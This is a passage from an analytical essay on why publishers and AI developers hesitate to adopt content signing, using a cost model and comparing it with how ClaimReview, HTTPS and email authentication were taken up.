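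Full Fact complained in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that fact-checkers had no warning. The British charity, which had received Google funding for other fact-checking tools, also suspected a connection with American political pressure against moderation, but said it didn't know Google's reasons. beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview* suggests another explanation, that Google's language models can now read an article without the tags. Full Fact later found that Google's results showed its check of crowd estimates for a London march with an extract from deep in the page, which made it look as if the march had been about the Iraq war.

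Fact-checkers kept using the markup. To build a test for automated fact-checking, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, collected about 398,000 tagged reviews from 848 publishers, dated from January 2016 to the end of March 2026, nine months after Google's announcement. They discarded about 64,000 of the reviews, or 16%, because the publishers didn't meet their standard for credible fact-checkers. Anyone can add the markup, so a program that relies on it also needs a list of trusted fact-checkers.

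If the number of tagged articles falls, Google's decision may be only part of the cause. More than 30 fact-checking projects stopped publishing in 2025, while 10 started. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) describes a severe funding shortage, made worse when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme.

### When signing pays

A simple model helps to explain these histories. Let *p* be the share of agent traffic that rewards signatures, for example by citing signed articles more often. Let *v* be what signing would be worth to a publisher each year if all agents rewarded it, and *c* what signing costs each year. The publisher gains from signing when:

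*p* × *v* > *c*

Suppose *v* is $200,000 and *c* is $20,000. Signing then pays only if *p* is above 10%. The threshold varies a great deal between publishers, as these invented figures show:

| Publisher | *v* | *c* | Signing pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large newspaper | $2,000,000 | $50,000 | 2.5% |
| Medium newspaper | $200,000 | $20,000 | 10% |
| Small newsroom | $20,000 | $20,000 | Never pays |
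| Small newsroom whose web host signs automatically | $20,000 | $500 | 2.5% |

The developer of an agent faces a similar choice. Suppose checking signatures costs it $1 million a year and would be worth $20 million if every item were signed. It needs at least 5% of items to be signed to break even. At 0.54%, the share in IPTC's November count of news images, checking is worth only about $108,000. Developers and publishers therefore wait for each other. Each is acting sensibly, although the medium newspaper would gain $180,000 a year and the developer $19 million if everyone acted together.

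Let's Encrypt broke a similar deadlock by reducing *c* almost to nothing. Browsers and mail providers instead raised *v* by threatening sites and senders with a loss, which counts towards *v* just as a reward does. A shop whose emails can't reach Gmail users loses all the sales those emails would have brought in, so it will go to some trouble to comply even if no other provider checks.

As ClaimReview showed, a search company can drop its reward for using a standard, and the yearly figures don't account for that risk. Most of the cost of signing comes at the start, when a publisher connects the tool to its other systems. Suppose the medium newspaper's $20,000 a year is really $60,000 up front, spread over four years, plus $5,000 a year to run. With *p* at 12%, it earns $24,000 a year and keeps $19,000 after running costs, so it needs more than three years to recover its investment. If the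 main search company drops the reward after two years, the newspaper loses $22,000. Fact-checkers could absorb Google's decision more easily because adding a few lines of code costs so little.

### Who could play the browser's part

One large company could be enough to start the process. If agents accounting for 30% of all traffic rewarded signatures, signing would be profitable for any publisher with a *v* above about $67,000 and a *c* of $20,000. Email is about that concentrated, with Google and Microsoft receiving the mail of 38.6% of the popular domains in Berezin's data. Google could act through its AI answers, and Microsoft through the index it sells to other companies' assistants. OpenAI could reward signatures in ChatGPT's search or ask for them in its licensing deals with publishers.

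In the example, a developer that starts checking signatures too early loses about $900,000 a year, which is too little to deter any of these companies. Giving the result real weight is harder, because nearly all honest news is unsigned. By contrast, browsers began warning about unencrypted pages when about half of page loads were already encrypted, and Google introduced its bulk-sender rules a decade after authenticated senders came to account for most genuine mail by volume.

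A company that acts alone also risks losing users to a rival whose agent gives fuller answers. Chrome and Firefox introduced their warnings at about the same time, and Google and Yahoo announced their rules together, so site owners and users had less reason to blame one company. AI developers can coordinate too, as four of them did on training opt-outs in October 2026. But regulators might object if dominant companies agreed to favour publishers that can afford to sign. Google's dispute with the European Commission over sponsored pages shows that a ranking rule can quickly become a competition case.

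A government could start with its own publications, as the United States did with email. Only about one agency domain in seven had DMARC when the US issued its directive, but the directive worked because the government could order its own agencies to comply. Public broadcasters could come next, although a government that gives technical orders to newsrooms should expect people to suspect its motives.

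Web hosts could do for signing what Let's Encrypt did for HTTPS, by signing automatically for their customers. A program can confirm in seconds that someone controls a domain. Confirming that an applicant is a particular newspaper usually requires a person to check documents, so a certificate in the publisher's name will probably never be as cheap as one that only verifies a domain. The postponed WordPress proposal ran into this difficulty.

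### Does nearly everything have to be signed?

Goedecke argues in *C2PA only works if everything is signed* that signing only AI-generated images is pointless, because anyone who wants to pass one off as a photograph can remove the signature. He thinks signatures become useful when unsigned photographs are rare enough to look suspicious, which requires every camera and phone to sign by default and every social media company to keep the data. He expects this to take many years but thinks it could eventually work well. He cites the image analysis site FotoForensics, which receives around a dozen signed images a week, or about 600 of the 900,000 images it processes in a year. Almost all the signed images are AI-generated.

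He is right about a photograph of unknown origin, where a missing signature will tell an agent almost nothing until most cameras sign.

News publishers can benefit much sooner, because a valid signature is useful even if only one publisher signs. When a user asks whether the BBC broadcast a clip, an agent that finds the BBC's signature on a matching file can answer yes. A missing signature can also be informative if the publisher is known to sign everything, as in the earlier example of France Télévisions' news programmes.

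Email shows how an agent could tell whether a missing signature is suspicious. DKIM alone had the weakness Goedecke describes, since an unsigned message might be legitimate. DMARC let each domain's owner announce how to treat unauthenticated messages, so a bank could protect its name even while most other domains did nothing. A publisher could make a similar announcement on its website, such as "every video we have published since January carries our signature". Agents would need a common format for these announcements, and publishers would have to be confident that their own systems never lose a signature. Many domain owners still aren't that confident about their email, which may be one reason so many keep their DMARC policy at "none".

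This narrower use works only when a forger claims to be a publisher that signs its content. It doesn't help with an eyewitness's unsigned video or a seller's doctored photograph of a lawn, and Goedecke's objection still applies to those.

### Where the comparison breaks down

HTTPS and email authentication check domains and don't require anyone to judge content. This made them fairly uncontroversial to enforce, but spammers could adopt them too. A fraudster can get a free certificate for a domain registered that morning and publish valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it. IETF's *DMARCbis* (2024), a draft of the current DMARC standard, states that DMARC doesn't address lookalike domains or misleading display names. Google's 65% reduction is in unauthenticated mail, so it doesn't show that fraud fell.

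Mail providers still benefited from authenticating spam, because they could attach a reputation to the domain that sent it. Signed web pages could help search companies in the same way, but someone would have to decide which signers deserve a bad reputation, and that decision is much more contentious for news than for junk mail. ClaimReview came closest to carrying judgements about truth. Google's withdrawal from it is only one case, and Google's stated reasons were not political, but publishers can hardly count on search companies to support such labels permanently.

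HTTPS also had a benefit that didn't depend on rewards from anyone else. A shop that encrypted its checkout page protected its customers' card numbers from the first day, even if no other site did. In the model, that would be an extra gain for the publisher that remains when *p* is zero. Until somebody checks it, a signed photograph benefits its publisher only by showing that the publisher takes the problem seriously.

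An HTTPS connection lasts seconds and involves two computers that both support the standard, but a photograph's signature has to survive every company that handles the file, and none of them loses anything by destroying it. Email forwarding poses the most similar problem. Twenty years after SPF appeared, mailing lists still cause trouble for administrators who want to enforce DMARC.
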